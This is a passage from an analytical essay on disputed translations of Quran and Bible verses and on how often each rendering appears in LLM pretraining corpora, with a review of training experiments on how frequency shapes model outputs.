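Bakhtiar, an Iranian-American scholar, thought "beat" was the wrong verb. Beliefnet's *Does the Quran Tolerate Domestic Abuse?* (2007) introduced her translation as an attempt to show that the verse doesn't permit domestic violence. In *Part 1* of her defence of the translation, published by Altmuslimah, she grants that nearly every English version has "beat them", but argues that the Prophet never beat anyone and went away when there was discord in his marriages. In *Part 2*, she adds that the verb is a command, so if it meant "beat them", the Prophet failed to carry it out. She reads it as "go away from them", which he did.

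Her argument works only if the third step is an order. If it is a discouraged permission, as jurists have commonly held, a husband can decline to use it without disobeying anyone. Her reading also fits poorly with a version of the farewell sermon preserved by the ninth-century hadith collector Muslim, in which the Prophet uses the same verb about wives and adds "not severely". Those words would make no sense after "go away from them".

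*Daraba* does have other meanings. In the Quran, people "strike" a parable when they set one out, and "strike" through the land when they travel. *Note on so-called "wife beating" verse 4:34 of the Quran*, published on an Ahmadi website, points to 43:5, where God asks whether he should *daraba* the Reminder "from you". Almost all translators render the verb there as "turn away" or "withdraw". The Pakistani scholar Tahir-ul-Qadri also cited the verb's range of meanings in classical Arabic to defend "turn them away" in 4:34. Ahmed Ali's translation, which Quran.is also carries, goes furthest from the usual sense, with "go to bed with them (when they are willing)".

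The main linguistic objection concerns the words around *daraba*. In 43:5 the phrase "from you" supplies the idea of "away", and in the verses about travel the verb comes with "in the land". In 4:34 it has only a direct object, the wives, and when its direct object is a person, *daraba* normally means "hit". "Turn them away" at least keeps the wives as the object, but "go away from them" needs a preposition that the Arabic doesn't have.

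A hostile blog post, *If Daraba Doesn't Mean Strike, Then What Does the Quran Mean Anywhere?*, calls new translations of *daraba* as something other than "strike" "damage control" by people working backward from an ethical conclusion. But a translator's motive doesn't show that the translation is wrong. The post's better argument is that the Quran plainly recommends a settlement where a wife fears *nushuz* from her husband, so Arabic had clear words for a milder step.

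The case for "strike" seems much stronger, and classical commentators and most translators agree on it. Reformers argue more convincingly when they accept that translation and question whether the permission still applies. Jagiella (2009), for instance, gives the verse with "hit/punish" but objects that people have too often used it to legitimise domestic violence.

### Quran 5:51: "friends", "allies" or "leaders"

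In 5:51 God tells believers not to take Jews and Christians as *awliya*. The singular, *wali*, can mean a friend, ally, helper, protector or legal guardian. Marmaduke Pickthall's 1930 translation has "friends", and Yusuf Ali has "friends and protectors". Saheeh International, as quoted in The Conversation's *Islamic religious texts must be read in context to understand blasphemy*, has "allies". A Muslim who reads "friends" may worry about having lunch with a Christian colleague, while one who reads "allies" is more likely to think of treaties and wars.

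The official translation from Indonesia's religious affairs ministry once used *pemimpin-pemimpin*, "leaders", in the verse. With that wording, the verse appears to settle whether a Muslim may vote for a Christian. Later editions, including the 2019 one, use *teman setia*, "loyal friends". Antara News quotes the older Indonesian wording alongside an English version that closely follows Saheeh International, including the square brackets around "in fact", but has "leader" where Saheeh has "allies". An English reader could therefore mistake the Indonesian rendering for Saheeh's.

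In September 2016 Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the Christian governor of Jakarta, usually known as Ahok, warned an audience about people who used Quran 5:51 to deceive them into not voting for him. A video of the remark spread widely, and the Islamic Defenders Front reported him for blasphemy. *MUI accuses Ahok of religious defamation* (Wijaya, 2016) reported that the Indonesian Ulema Council, a national body of Muslim clerics, declared on 11 October that he had committed blasphemy. *Ahok statement is a blasphemy and has legal consequences* (2016) quotes the council's chairman, Ma'ruf Amin, as saying that the verse explicitly forbids Muslims to have Jewish or Christian leaders. "Leaders" is one reading of the verse's word *awliya*, but Amin presented it as the verse's plain meaning.

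Azis Anwar Fachrudin disputed this in a commentary for CRCS UGM, a religious studies centre in Yogyakarta. He pointed out that most contemporary translations don't use the word "leader". He also warned that applying the rule consistently would exclude non-Muslim ministers and even non-Muslim bosses in companies where Muslims work.

The case against Ahok also involved the Indonesian verb *memakai*, "to use". Linguists argued that he was criticising an interpretation and not the Quran, because he had spoken of people *using* the verse to deceive. But Miftachul Akhyar, an expert witness from the Muslim organisation Nahdlatul Ulama, testified that Ahok had misled people by saying that the verse deceived them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Religious expert says Ahok's remarks blasphemous* (2017). Ahok lost the election in April 2017, and in May a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

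The translation explains only part of this. The Conversation notes that both religious and political interests lay behind the mass protests against him. But the word "leaders" made the verse easy to use in an election, since nobody had to explain how a warning about alliances applied to voting.

The next clause of the verse, which says Jews and Christians are *awliya* of one another, is good evidence against "leaders". It is hard to see how two groups could be each other's leaders, though they could be each other's allies. Commentators also connect the verse with events in Medina, where one of Muhammad's followers renounced his alliance with a Jewish tribe and another man kept his.

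Translating the word as "allies" still doesn't settle how a Muslim should vote. A cleric could argue that if God forbids even an alliance with Christians, he must also forbid a Christian governor. Another could accept "leaders" and think the verse was meant for a community at war.

### Quran 1:7: commentary inside the verse

Observant Muslims recite the Quran's first chapter in each of their daily prayers. It ends by asking for guidance along the path of those whom God has blessed, not of those who earned anger or those who went astray. The Arabic doesn't name either group, but many classical commentaries identify those who earned anger as Jews and those who went astray as Christians. They rely on hadith, including one in which the Prophet makes the identification.

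Muhammad Taqi al-Din al-Hilali and Muhammad Muhsin Khan, who worked together at the Islamic University of Madinah, put this explanation inside the verse in their English translation. Yakubovych compared editions of the translation and found that publishers removed the explanation, restored it and removed it again.

| Editions of Hilali-Khan | Addition after "Your anger" | Addition after "went astray" |
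|---|---|---|
| 1977 (Chicago), 1978 (Ankara) | "(such as, Jews)" | "(such as the Christians)" |
| 1994 and 1996 (Darussalam, Riyadh) | None | None |
| 1997 (Darussalam and the King Fahd Complex) | Jews named | Christians named |
| 2013 and 2019 | "(i.e., those who knew the Truth, but did not follow it)" | "(i.e., those who did not follow the Truth out of ignorance and error)" |

Yakubovych thinks Darussalam, a commercial publisher, dropped the names because it was selling the book in the West. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the names were back in a 1997 Darussalam edition.

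The most recent wording comes from the same commentary tradition, though it looks neutral. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator the translators relied on heavily, wrote that the Jews earned anger because they knew the truth and abandoned it, while the Christians went astray for lack of knowledge. The later editors kept these reasons but removed the names of the two groups.

Ibn Kathir's view is mainstream in classical tafsir, and a translator may reasonably want readers to know it, but the difficulty is where to put it. An English version on IslamContent gives the verse without commentary and puts "like the Jews" and "like the Christians" in footnotes. Its readers get much the same commentary as readers of the 1977 Hilali-Khan, but they can tell which words are the Quran's and which are explanation.

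Brackets make it hard to tell translation from interpretation because translators also use them for harmless purposes, and readers who find those uses helpful have little reason to suspect the others. In Hilali-Khan's 2:275, "(usury)" explains the Arabic word *riba*, and in 5:5 "(Lawful to you in marriage)" completes a sentence that would otherwise sound broken in English. In 100:6, however, the first edition has "man is ungrateful to his Lord", while the 1996 and 1997 editions have "man (disbeliever)", which narrows a statement about human beings to one about disbelievers.

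In 24:31, the first edition tells women to draw their veils over "their necks and bosoms". Later editions keep the Arabic word *juyubihinna* and explain it in brackets as "their bodies, faces, necks and bosoms", so a woman who follows them has to cover her face. The historian Henri Lauzière, whom Yakubovych cites, argues that al-Hilali didn't support this practice and that Saudi religious scholars demanded the change. In *Qur'an translation of the week #103*, a post on the website of the research project GloQur, Yakubovych writes that such additions remove the distinction between translation and commentary.

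Unlike a footnote, an explanation added inside a verse is copied along with the verse, but the marking that shows it is an addition can be lost. Nasr put the additions to his Portuguese translation in bold, but a 2020 Brazilian edition printed everything in the same type. Yakubovych notes that readers of that edition cannot tell Nasr's explanations from the translated text.

Some translations include commentary without marking it. The Arabic of 2:138 has *sibgha*, literally a colour or dye. Pickthall has "colour", and an early edition of Yusuf Ali has "baptism". Saheeh International has "the religion of Allah", with no brackets around "religion", so an English reader would not know that the verse mentions a colour. Modern commentators from the Salafi movement favour this explanation of the word. The movement seeks to follow the earliest generations of Muslims and rejects metaphorical readings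 of God's attributes.

Removing words can also bring a commentary tradition into a translation. In Yusuf Ali's 7:54, God is "firmly established on the Throne (Of authority)", and a note explains the throne as a metaphor. For its 1985 edition, the King Fahd Complex had the wording changed to "He settled Himself on the Throne" and that part of the note removed. The revision still carried Yusuf Ali's name, so a reader could attribute to him a literal reading he had argued against.

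### How a few English versions became common

Aldeeb (2023), in *Traces of Ideologies in Four English Translations of the Qur’ān*, counts more than 150 English translations of the Quran. Only a few are regularly found in mosques and bookshops. Saudi funding is part of the reason, although its effect was less direct than the size of the King Fahd Complex might suggest.

The Complex can print up to ten million books a year, and by 2013 it had produced about 270 million copies of its Arabic Quran. Yakubovych, whose Ukrainian translation the Complex published, writes that it deliberately limits its print runs of translations. It gives these copies away, and bookshops almost never stock them. In his view, a translation becomes popular only when other publishers reprint it.

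The history of Hilali-Khan fits this account fairly well. A Pakistani paper mill paid for the first edition, which Kazi Publications published in Chicago in 1977. It drew very little notice. A Turkish publisher printed 10,000 copies in 1978, and a Saudi government office sponsored a small edition in 1985. The translation circulated widely after Darussalam began selling a revised version in 1994 and the Complex adopted it in 1997. Yakubovych quotes the scholar Stefan Wild, who by 2015 considered it the most widely disseminated Quran in Islamic bookshops and Sunni mosques across the English-speaking world.

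Yakubovych credits the Complex's edition with vastly increasing the translation's popularity, which seems inconsistent with his remarks about small print runs. The Complex's reputation may have mattered more than the number of copies it printed, since many Muslims treat its label as a guarantee of quality and other publishers have kept the label on their reprints. He also thinks Darussalam's ten or so reprints are probably why the book is still easy to find in the West. The translation's popularity also brought critics, including Mohammed, who compared it to a "supremacist Muslim, anti-Semitic, anti-Christian polemic".

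Yusuf Ali's and Pickthall's translations had many years to spread before newer ones appeared. The Muslim World League, a Saudi-backed missionary organisation, reprinted Pickthall in 1977 and gave away copies through its United Nations office in New York. The Complex printed its revised Yusuf Ali from 1985 until Hilali-Khan replaced it in 1997. American publishers then continued with their own edition of Yusuf Ali, and Turkey's religious affairs directorate printed one in 2017. Yakubovych judges Yusuf Ali's translation more successful than any the Complex has published, even though its English was already old-fashioned when it first appeared.

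Saheeh International spread without official Saudi backing. Its three translators considered correcting the English of Hilali-Khan, then decided to start again. They left their names off the first edition, which may be why *Quran and women*, an online reprint of Bakhtiar's preface, introduces her version as the first English Quran by an American woman. Al-Muntada al-Islami, an Islamic charity in London, gave copies away, and Yakubovych reports that almost every Sunni mosque in Britain now has the translation. He attributes its popularity mainly to its plain English and partly to the free copies. GloQur's *Qur’an translation of the week #204* lists *The Clear Quran* among the most popular English translations in print and says this is partly because Darussalam distributes it cheaply.

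Websites can offer dozens of versions at almost no cost, and according to Yakubovych, nearly all the big Islamic sites carry texts based on Hilali-Khan. But a visitor who never opens the settings sees only the default. The small site quran-pk.netlify.app takes its translations from the same database as Quran.com but defaults to Saheeh International, while Quran.com's English pages open in *The Clear Quran*. At 4:34, the smaller site therefore shows "strike them" by default, and Quran.com shows "discipline them (gently)".

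## What counts of training data show

Crawlers, the programs that save web pages for pretraining corpora, probably save only the default translation on a Quran website. If so, the imbalance among translations on the web should carry over into the text that models learn from. But researchers have mostly counted websites and topics in published corpora, and hardly ever translations.

### Bible sites in small languages

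*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The corpus covers more than a thousand languages, though not English, and is divided into 1,868 language-script pairs, so Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and in Latin letters counts as two pairs. In 1,320 of the pairs, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible- or Wikipedia-related sites.

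To get this figure, the team listed the sites that supplied each small language's documents and averaged each site's share across languages. They picked out the Bible and Wikipedia sites near the top by hand, then calculated what share of each language's documents came from them. The Bible list had about 40 sites, including bible.com, biblegateway.com and the Jehovah's Witnesses' jw.org, and the Wikipedia list had four. The figure of 1,320 combines both kinds of site, though Bible sites account for most of the result. For example, it would include a hypothetical language with 30% of its documents from Bible sites and 25% from Wikipedia.

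Each pair also counts equally, even though Russian has 699 million documents and 642 of the pairs have 100 or fewer. The 70% is therefore a share of languages, and the Bible surely makes up a far smaller share of all the text in FineWeb2.

The software that sorted FineWeb2's pages by language may have favoured scripture. For many small languages, the only clean text available to train the software came from the Bible, so it may recognise biblical text more readily than other writing. That would make FineWeb2 a poor guide to what people write online in those languages, but it would still show what a model trained on it learns from.

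A bigger limitation is that knowing the site doesn't identify the translation. Bible.com and biblegateway.com each carry many versions. A page from jw.org might be a chapter of the New World Translation, which has "a god" in John 1:1, or an article about money or relationships. The lack of a Quran site on the list doesn't show that Quran text is rare, because the team was labelling only Bible and Wikipedia sites.

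In many small languages, training data may contain only one translation. *The eBible Corpus* (2023) contains 1,009 translations of scripture in 833 languages. Because there are only 176 more translations than languages, at least 657 of the languages have a single version. A model that learns such a language largely from this corpus is trained on one rendering of each disputed word, without the alternatives in the footnotes, which the corpus leaves out.

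### Witness magazines and the missing Quran

An older corpus, *JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019), consists entirely of text from one religious publisher. It contains articles from jw.org in more than 300 languages, matched sentence by sentence, with about 100,000 matched sentences for the average pair of languages. Its 1.33 million articles, mostly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, total 1.48 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That averages nearly 5 million tokens per language, several times the length of a Bible. Much of the text explains scripture, so a model trained on JW300 would have learned from a commentary tradition as well as from quoted verses.

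JW300's distributor has taken it down after a copyright complaint, according to *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022). *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024), a paper on the ethics of using religious texts in language technology, describes how copyright also affected Masakhane, a grassroots African research group. Masakhane trained translation models on JW300 until 2023, when it received legal advice that this breached copyright. It then asked Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they declined.

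No single corpus seems to have taken JW300's place. Researchers who want permissively licensed scripture can use the eBible corpus, and others have gone back to jw.org. For *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple assembled 38,578 sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole with English and Portuguese equivalents. About 96% came from the Bible or Witness publications. Unlike the large web counts, theirs identifies the Bible versions, such as the NIV for the English verses. They share the data only on request, partly because of the publishers' copyright terms. Witness text still appears in newer corpora despite the removal of JW300, since FineWeb2 includes jw.org.

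Another corpus, MADLAD-400, was built from Common Crawl in 2023. Its makers audited a preliminary version covering 498 languages, examining the text itself and not only which site it came from. According to Hutchinson, they found "significant amounts" of Bible text in 141 languages, Jehovah's Witness text in 37, and text from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in two. They reported no significant amounts of Quran text in any language.

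The released version of MADLAD-400 has 419 languages, so the audit doesn't describe exactly what developers downloaded. FineWeb2 has since overtaken MADLAD-400, with more languages and more recent pages. The difference between 28% of languages in the audit and 70% in FineWeb2 doesn't show that the Bible's share has risen. The FineWeb2 figure includes Wikipedia and uses a fixed threshold of half the documents, whereas the auditors judged what was "significant".

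The audit doesn't mention the Quran, perhaps partly because Christians and Muslims treat translation differently. Christian organisations have translated the Bible into more than 2,000 languages, often to win converts, while most Muslims consider the Quran scripture only in Arabic. A single book is also hard to notice in a language with plenty of other text. The Arabic Quran has roughly 77,000 words and FineWeb2 has nearly 33 billion words of Standard Arabic, so one copy would make up about 0.0002% of the total.

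Quran text gets into training data when developers look for it. For *SERENGETI* (2022), a project to train models for African languages, researchers took religious text from online Bibles and Qurans, jw.org and the Book of Mormon. They don't name the translations in their list of sources.

### English by topic and by site

Nobody appears to have published a count of Bible or Quran versions in an open English corpus. The closest substitutes are counts by topic and by website.

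In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 topics. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained a small model to imitate its labels. Religion, which included spirituality, made up 4.8% of the tokens, or 9.6 billion, thousands of times the length of a Bible. The team had already removed duplicates, so complete copies of scripture can't account for much of this. Most of it is probably sermons, blog posts and other writing about religion.

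Developers usually filter such text further, and their filters change the share without anyone deciding anything about religion.

| Selection from the same 200 billion tokens | Share about religion |
|---|---|
| Before selection | 4.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, which favours educational pages | 8.1% |
| DCLM filter, which favours text resembling chatbot answers | 5.7% |
| Mixture chosen to improve scores on two benchmarks | 3.2% |

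The FineWeb-Edu filter also roughly quadrupled the share of encyclopedia-style articles and cut the share of personal blogs by about a third. If it has the same effect on religious pages, the filtered data would contain fewer devotional posts that quote "virgin" and more articles explaining why translators disagree. Wettig and colleagues measured these changes across all topics together, so this is only a guess.

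Counts by site date back to C4, an English corpus from 2019 that is much smaller than newer ones. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists C4's largest sources, which include patent databases, Wikipedia and newspapers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that even the largest, Google's patent site, supplied less than 0.05% of the corpus. So no Bible site could dominate C4 the way Bible sites dominate the data for many small languages in FineWeb2. A common translation's advantage would have to come from appearing on many sites.

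English writing about Islam may be scarcer. *Leveraging Domain Adaptation and Data Augmentation to Improve Qur'anic IR* (2023), a paper on improving search in the Quran, reports a shortage of it and describes a collection of about 47 million words. Some 28 million came from books by Islamic scholars, including commentaries on the Quran, and only 2.5 million from Common Crawl. But the 2.5 million is what remained after a keyword search and further filtering, so Common Crawl may well contain much more.

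A proper count of how often each translation appears could start from a newer corpus. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes 23.6 billion web documents that the company Essential AI labelled by subject, using a public-domain equivalent of the Dewey Decimal System. A researcher could search only the pages labelled as religion for each translation's wording, though this would miss verses on pages about other subjects, such as music.

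### Copyright, quotation and duplicates

Hutchinson lists public-domain status among the reasons researchers give for using the Bible, but only some translations have it. Outside the United Kingdom, anyone may put the whole KJV on a website. The NIV, ESV and NRSV are under copyright, so a site needs permission to carry them in full. Complete copies online should therefore lean towards old versions, which mostly have "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14. The Jewish Publication Society's 1917 translation, which is free to copy in the United States, is an exception because it has "young woman". GetReligion's tally counted each English version once, so it doesn't reflect how many copies of each are online.

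Copyright limits how many sites carry a translation, but crawlers can still save the sites that have permission. It has less effect on short quotations, which publishers generally allow. Preachers tend to quote the version their church uses, which in many churches is now the NIV or the ESV. So these quotations push the count towards modern versions, although sites also reprint centuries-old commentaries that quote older ones. Copyright seems to matter less for English Qurans, since several of the common ones have spread partly through free copies.

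People also quote famous verses more often than others. A complete Bible contains Isaiah 7:14 once, but a church's archive of Christmas sermons may contain it hundreds of times, usually with an explanation. A translation's share of the complete Bibles in training data could therefore differ greatly from its share of all the appearances of a disputed verse.

Developers then remove duplicates. For FineWeb2, they used MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. MinHash gives each page a set of fingerprints, and any one fingerprint matches between two pages with probability *s*. The developers used 14 groups of eight fingerprints and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight matched in at least one group. The probability of that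 is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is almost 100% when *s* is 0.9, 77% when it is 0.75, and 5% when it is 0.5.

Two plain copies of Isaiah 7 in the KJV share nearly all their sequences, so only one is likely to survive deduplication, but two sermons that quote the same verse share very few, so both stay. If the web had 5,000 plain copies of the chapter in the KJV and 50 in the NRSV (both numbers are invented), perfect deduplication would leave one of each. The frequency of each rendering would then depend almost entirely on how often other texts quote it.

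Deduplication would probably leave the KJV some of its lead, because different menus, notes and advertisements make web copies of the same chapter less alike. The effect also depends on how developers remove duplicates. Penedo and colleagues removed them across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, while the developers of FineWeb, the earlier English corpus, removed them only within each snapshot. A Bible page that has been online for ten years could therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

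Developers may also restore some duplication on purpose. The FineWeb2 team recorded how many near-copies each page kept after deduplication had, and found that models improved when training repeated some pages up to ten times. They gave the most repeats to pages whose number of copies was associated with good quality. In French, pages with no copies and pages with the most copies both scored poorly on quality. A moderately copied Bible chapter might therefore get more repeats than one that appears on thousands of sites. Anyone counting translations would have to say whether they counted before or after these steps, and the later count is closer to what a model is trained on.

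### Counting a distinguishing phrase

One way to count translations is to search the whole corpus for wording that only one of them uses. For Isaiah 7:14, a researcher might compare counts of "a virgin shall conceive", from the KJV, and "the young woman is with child", from the NRSV. Matthew 1:23 complicates the comparison because it quotes the same prophecy.

| Version | Isaiah 7:14 | Matthew 1:23 |
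|---|---|---|
| KJV | "a virgin shall conceive" | "a virgin shall be with child" |
| RSV | "a young woman shall conceive" | "a virgin shall conceive" |
| NRSV | "the young woman is with child" | "the virgin shall conceive" |
| NIV (2011) | "the virgin will conceive" | "the virgin will conceive" |
| ESV | "the virgin shall conceive" | "the virgin shall conceive" |

A search for "a virgin shall conceive" finds Isaiah in the KJV, but also Matthew in the RSV. Every complete copy of the RSV would add one to the count for "virgin", even though it has "young woman" in Isaiah. The same search misses the NIV and the ESV, two of the most popular versions with "virgin" in Isaiah. A search for the NRSV's phrase also misses the RSV's "young woman".

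Handel's *Messiah* sets the KJV's words to music, so the phrase "a virgin shall conceive" also appears in librettos, concert programmes and reviews. Training on those pages might well help a model recite the line, but it teaches the model little about what Isaiah meant. Other pages quote the phrase to reject it, as in "the Hebrew does not mean that a virgin shall conceive".

To see how much this could matter, suppose a researcher found 10,000 pages with the first phrase and 1,000 with the second, and sorted them by hand. All the numbers in this table are invented.

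| What the page contains | "a virgin shall conceive" | "the young woman is with child" |
|---|---|---|
| Isaiah 7:14, with no mention of a dispute | 4,000 | 600 |
| Matthew 1:23 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Handel's *Messiah* | 2,000 | 0 |
| Discussion of the translation | 1,000 | 350 |
| Anything else | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The first search gives a raw ratio of "virgin" to "young woman" of ten to one, but for plain uses of Isaiah the ratio is less than seven to one. If searches for the wording of other versions then added 3,500 such pages with "virgin" and 900 with "young woman", the ratio would drop to five to one, half the raw figure.

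The share of pages that discuss the translation may matter more than the ratio between the two renderings. In this invented corpus, 35% of the pages with "young woman" discuss the translation, compared with 10% of those with "virgin". In a model's training data, "young woman" would therefore often appear as one side of an argument, while "virgin" would often appear simply as the text of the verse. A real count should record how often both renderings occur on the same page.

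A researcher could sort a random sample of 200 pages, rather than every page, and estimate a share of 40% to within about seven percentage points. Searching for a longer phrase also helps tell the sources apart. The KJV's Isaiah continues "and shall call his name Immanuel", while Handel's text has "Emmanuel" and the RSV's Matthew has "his name shall be called Emmanuel". But the longer search misses every quotation that stops at "conceive".

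To separate complete copies from quotations, the researcher could also search for a verse that few people quote, such as Isaiah 7:20. The number of pages with the KJV's wording of that verse should be close to the number of KJV copies of the chapter. If many more pages have the KJV's wording of verse 14, the excess comes mostly from quotations, including the text of Handel's *Messiah*.

A count of English Qurans would face different problems. "Strike them", Saheeh International's older wording in 4:34, is a common English phrase, so a search would need to include some of the surrounding words. The search would also find every copy of the newer "strike them [lightly]", which the researcher would have to subtract. If cleaning the corpus had removed text in square brackets, the two editions would look the same at that point in the verse.

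## What controlled training experiments show about frequency

Counting words might show that "virgin" appears five times as often as "young woman" in a corpus, but it can't show whether the imbalance changes a model's answers. To test that, a researcher has to change how often each of two conflicting claims appears in training while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have done this with algebra, invented people and English verbs, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment on disputed passages of scripture.

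### When rival answers are equally common

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model is more likely to give correct or wrong answers when both appear equally often in its training data. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, each wrong solution had a random error. In another, the errors were consistent, because the same false rule produced every wrong solution to a given type of problem. Such a rule might expand *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

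He then added up the probabilities that a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his program could have written, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Model size in the table is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model size | Correct solution's share, random errors | Correct solution's share, consistent errors |
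|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The three larger models learned from a much bigger set of problems, and Krestnikov tested them on new ones. These models modestly favored the correct solution when the errors were random, but had no clear preference when the errors were consistent. On the original 5,000 problems, models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters showed no preference for the correct solution even when the errors were random, though his measure underrates very small models.

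The important factor seems to be whether a model can predict the error. In a further test, a digit in each problem determined which wrong answer went with it. Models that could learn this pattern gave the correct answer a share of only 43% to 45%, although they still rated it above the wrong answer that the digit determined.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing the names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models preferred the original version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases, slightly less often than chance.

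A settled rival translation resembles that fixed list of names. Every copy of the RSV has "young woman" in Isaiah 7:14, and commentaries that use the RSV tend to explain the verse accordingly. Jehovah's Witness magazines agree with "a god" in John 1:1. Random errors are more like misprints, which differ from copy to copy. If Krestnikov's results carry over, training would tend to discount misprints, but it wouldn't by itself favour a well-supported rendering over a poorly supported one that a community repeats consistently. The model's preference between those two would then depend on how often each appears in the training data.

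He found an exception in one consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem. Against this rule, the correct answer kept a share of about 56% in the 86-million-parameter model. He has no explanation for this, so it isn't clear which properties let a consistent error do as well as the correct answer.

Krestnikov claimed more in the first version of the paper and has since withdrawn several of its conclusions. He had compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If wrong solutions come in ten forms, each gets about a tenth of the probability that goes to errors, so the correct solution is more probable than any of them even when the model has no preference between correct and wrong solutions.

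The same arithmetic could affect translations. Suppose that 40% of the copies of 1 Corinthians 6:9 in a corpus shared one wording, while the other 60% were split among five wordings of a rival reading, at 12% each. A model that always picks the most likely wording would then give the first reading, even though most copies support the rival.

### When one answer is more common

Krestnikov next made the consistent errors more common than the correct solutions, using his smallest model.

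| False solutions in the training data | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The model followed the majority, but these figures don't show that it exaggerated the majority's share. A model that had learned the 60% proportion perfectly would give the false solution a 60% chance in every pair, and so would prefer it every time. The score of 72% suggests that this very small model learned the proportion imperfectly.

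Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used larger models and facts that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They invented 50 pairs of people, along with institutions for them to belong to. If we call one pair Ada and Bea, and their institutions a college and a museum, the training sentences mentioned Ada more often with the museum and Bea more often with the college.

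The test prompt gave short biographies of both women and asked a question whose only correct answer was Ada. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help identify the right woman. If the model favoured Bea more when the prompt mentioned the college than when it mentioned the museum, the extra training sentences must have caused the difference.

Each person had 40 training sentences. The rarer link appeared in two of them, the more common one appeared in two to 28, and the rest were neutral. The team trained only the last four layers of three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters, and ran every condition three times. The table shows the average lean towards the wrong person, as a difference in log-probability per token.

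| Sentences with the more common link | 2 | 8–9 | 15 | 21–22 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The lean grew with frequency in all three models. Only the schedule of sentences changed, so this is good evidence that frequency caused the lean. But Llama's trend was about a tenth as steep as Ministral's, and the scores measure how far a preference moved, not how often the model named the wrong person.

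Choosing between two English verb patterns is closer to choosing between two translations, since both patterns can say the same thing. People say both "gave the books to the library" and "gave the library the books", but with "donate", only the first pattern sounds right. Linguists who believe in *statistical pre-emption* think this is because people keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where "donated the library the books" would have done just as well, and conclude that the second form is wrong.

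Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They used 20 verbs, changing the frequencies for ten and keeping the other ten as controls. Each condition had 5,000 training sentences and five runs. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to a word, so each additional bit means the word is half as likely. Before the extra training, the unusual form was about 0.9 bits per word more surprising than the usual one.

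| Change to the training sentences | Change in the gap, in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Three times as many of the usual form | +0.73 |
| Equal numbers of both forms | −0.43 |
| Three times as many of the unusual form | −0.29 |
| Balanced sentences for the control verbs | +0.03 |

Tripling the usual form had more than twice the effect of tripling the unusual one. If only the ratio between the forms mattered, the two effects should have been equal and opposite, because tripling either form changes the ratio by the same factor. Guo and colleagues argue that the difference is due to pre-emption, in which an established form actively suppresses the competing form. But they acknowledge another explanation, which is that GPT-2 had already seen the usual form far more often in pretraining, so further examples of it reinforced an existing tendency.

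Another odd result is that training on equal numbers of both forms moved the model further than tripling the unusual form did. Frequency alone could explain this only if the usual form had started out more than three times as common as the unusual one.

On either explanation, a developer who noticed that "virgin" dominated an already trained model's data might find that further training on pages with "young woman" has less effect than hoped. In GPT-2, the usual form remained more probable than the unusual one even after training on extra examples of the unusual form.

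These models are all tiny by current standards, and the evidence from larger ones is correlational. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and a public training corpus. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact correctly.

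*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of names in a question affected the answers of a related model with 32 billion parameters. When one spouse was famous and the other obscure, the model confirmed 71% of marriages if the famous name came first and 45% if the obscure name did. When both names were very common, the order made no significant difference.

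Such correlations can't establish cause, because common facts may also be simpler or better explained. The facts also had no serious competing claims, so these studies measured whether a model knew something, not which of two claims it preferred. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies pairs of statements that share some wording, which is closer to the case of two translations. According to the summary in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), it found that more common knowledge suppresses less common knowledge, and that errors rise with the logarithm of the more common knowledge's popularity. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) adds that this can be worse in larger models, because they extend the dominant pattern more quickly.

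### When context settles the meaning

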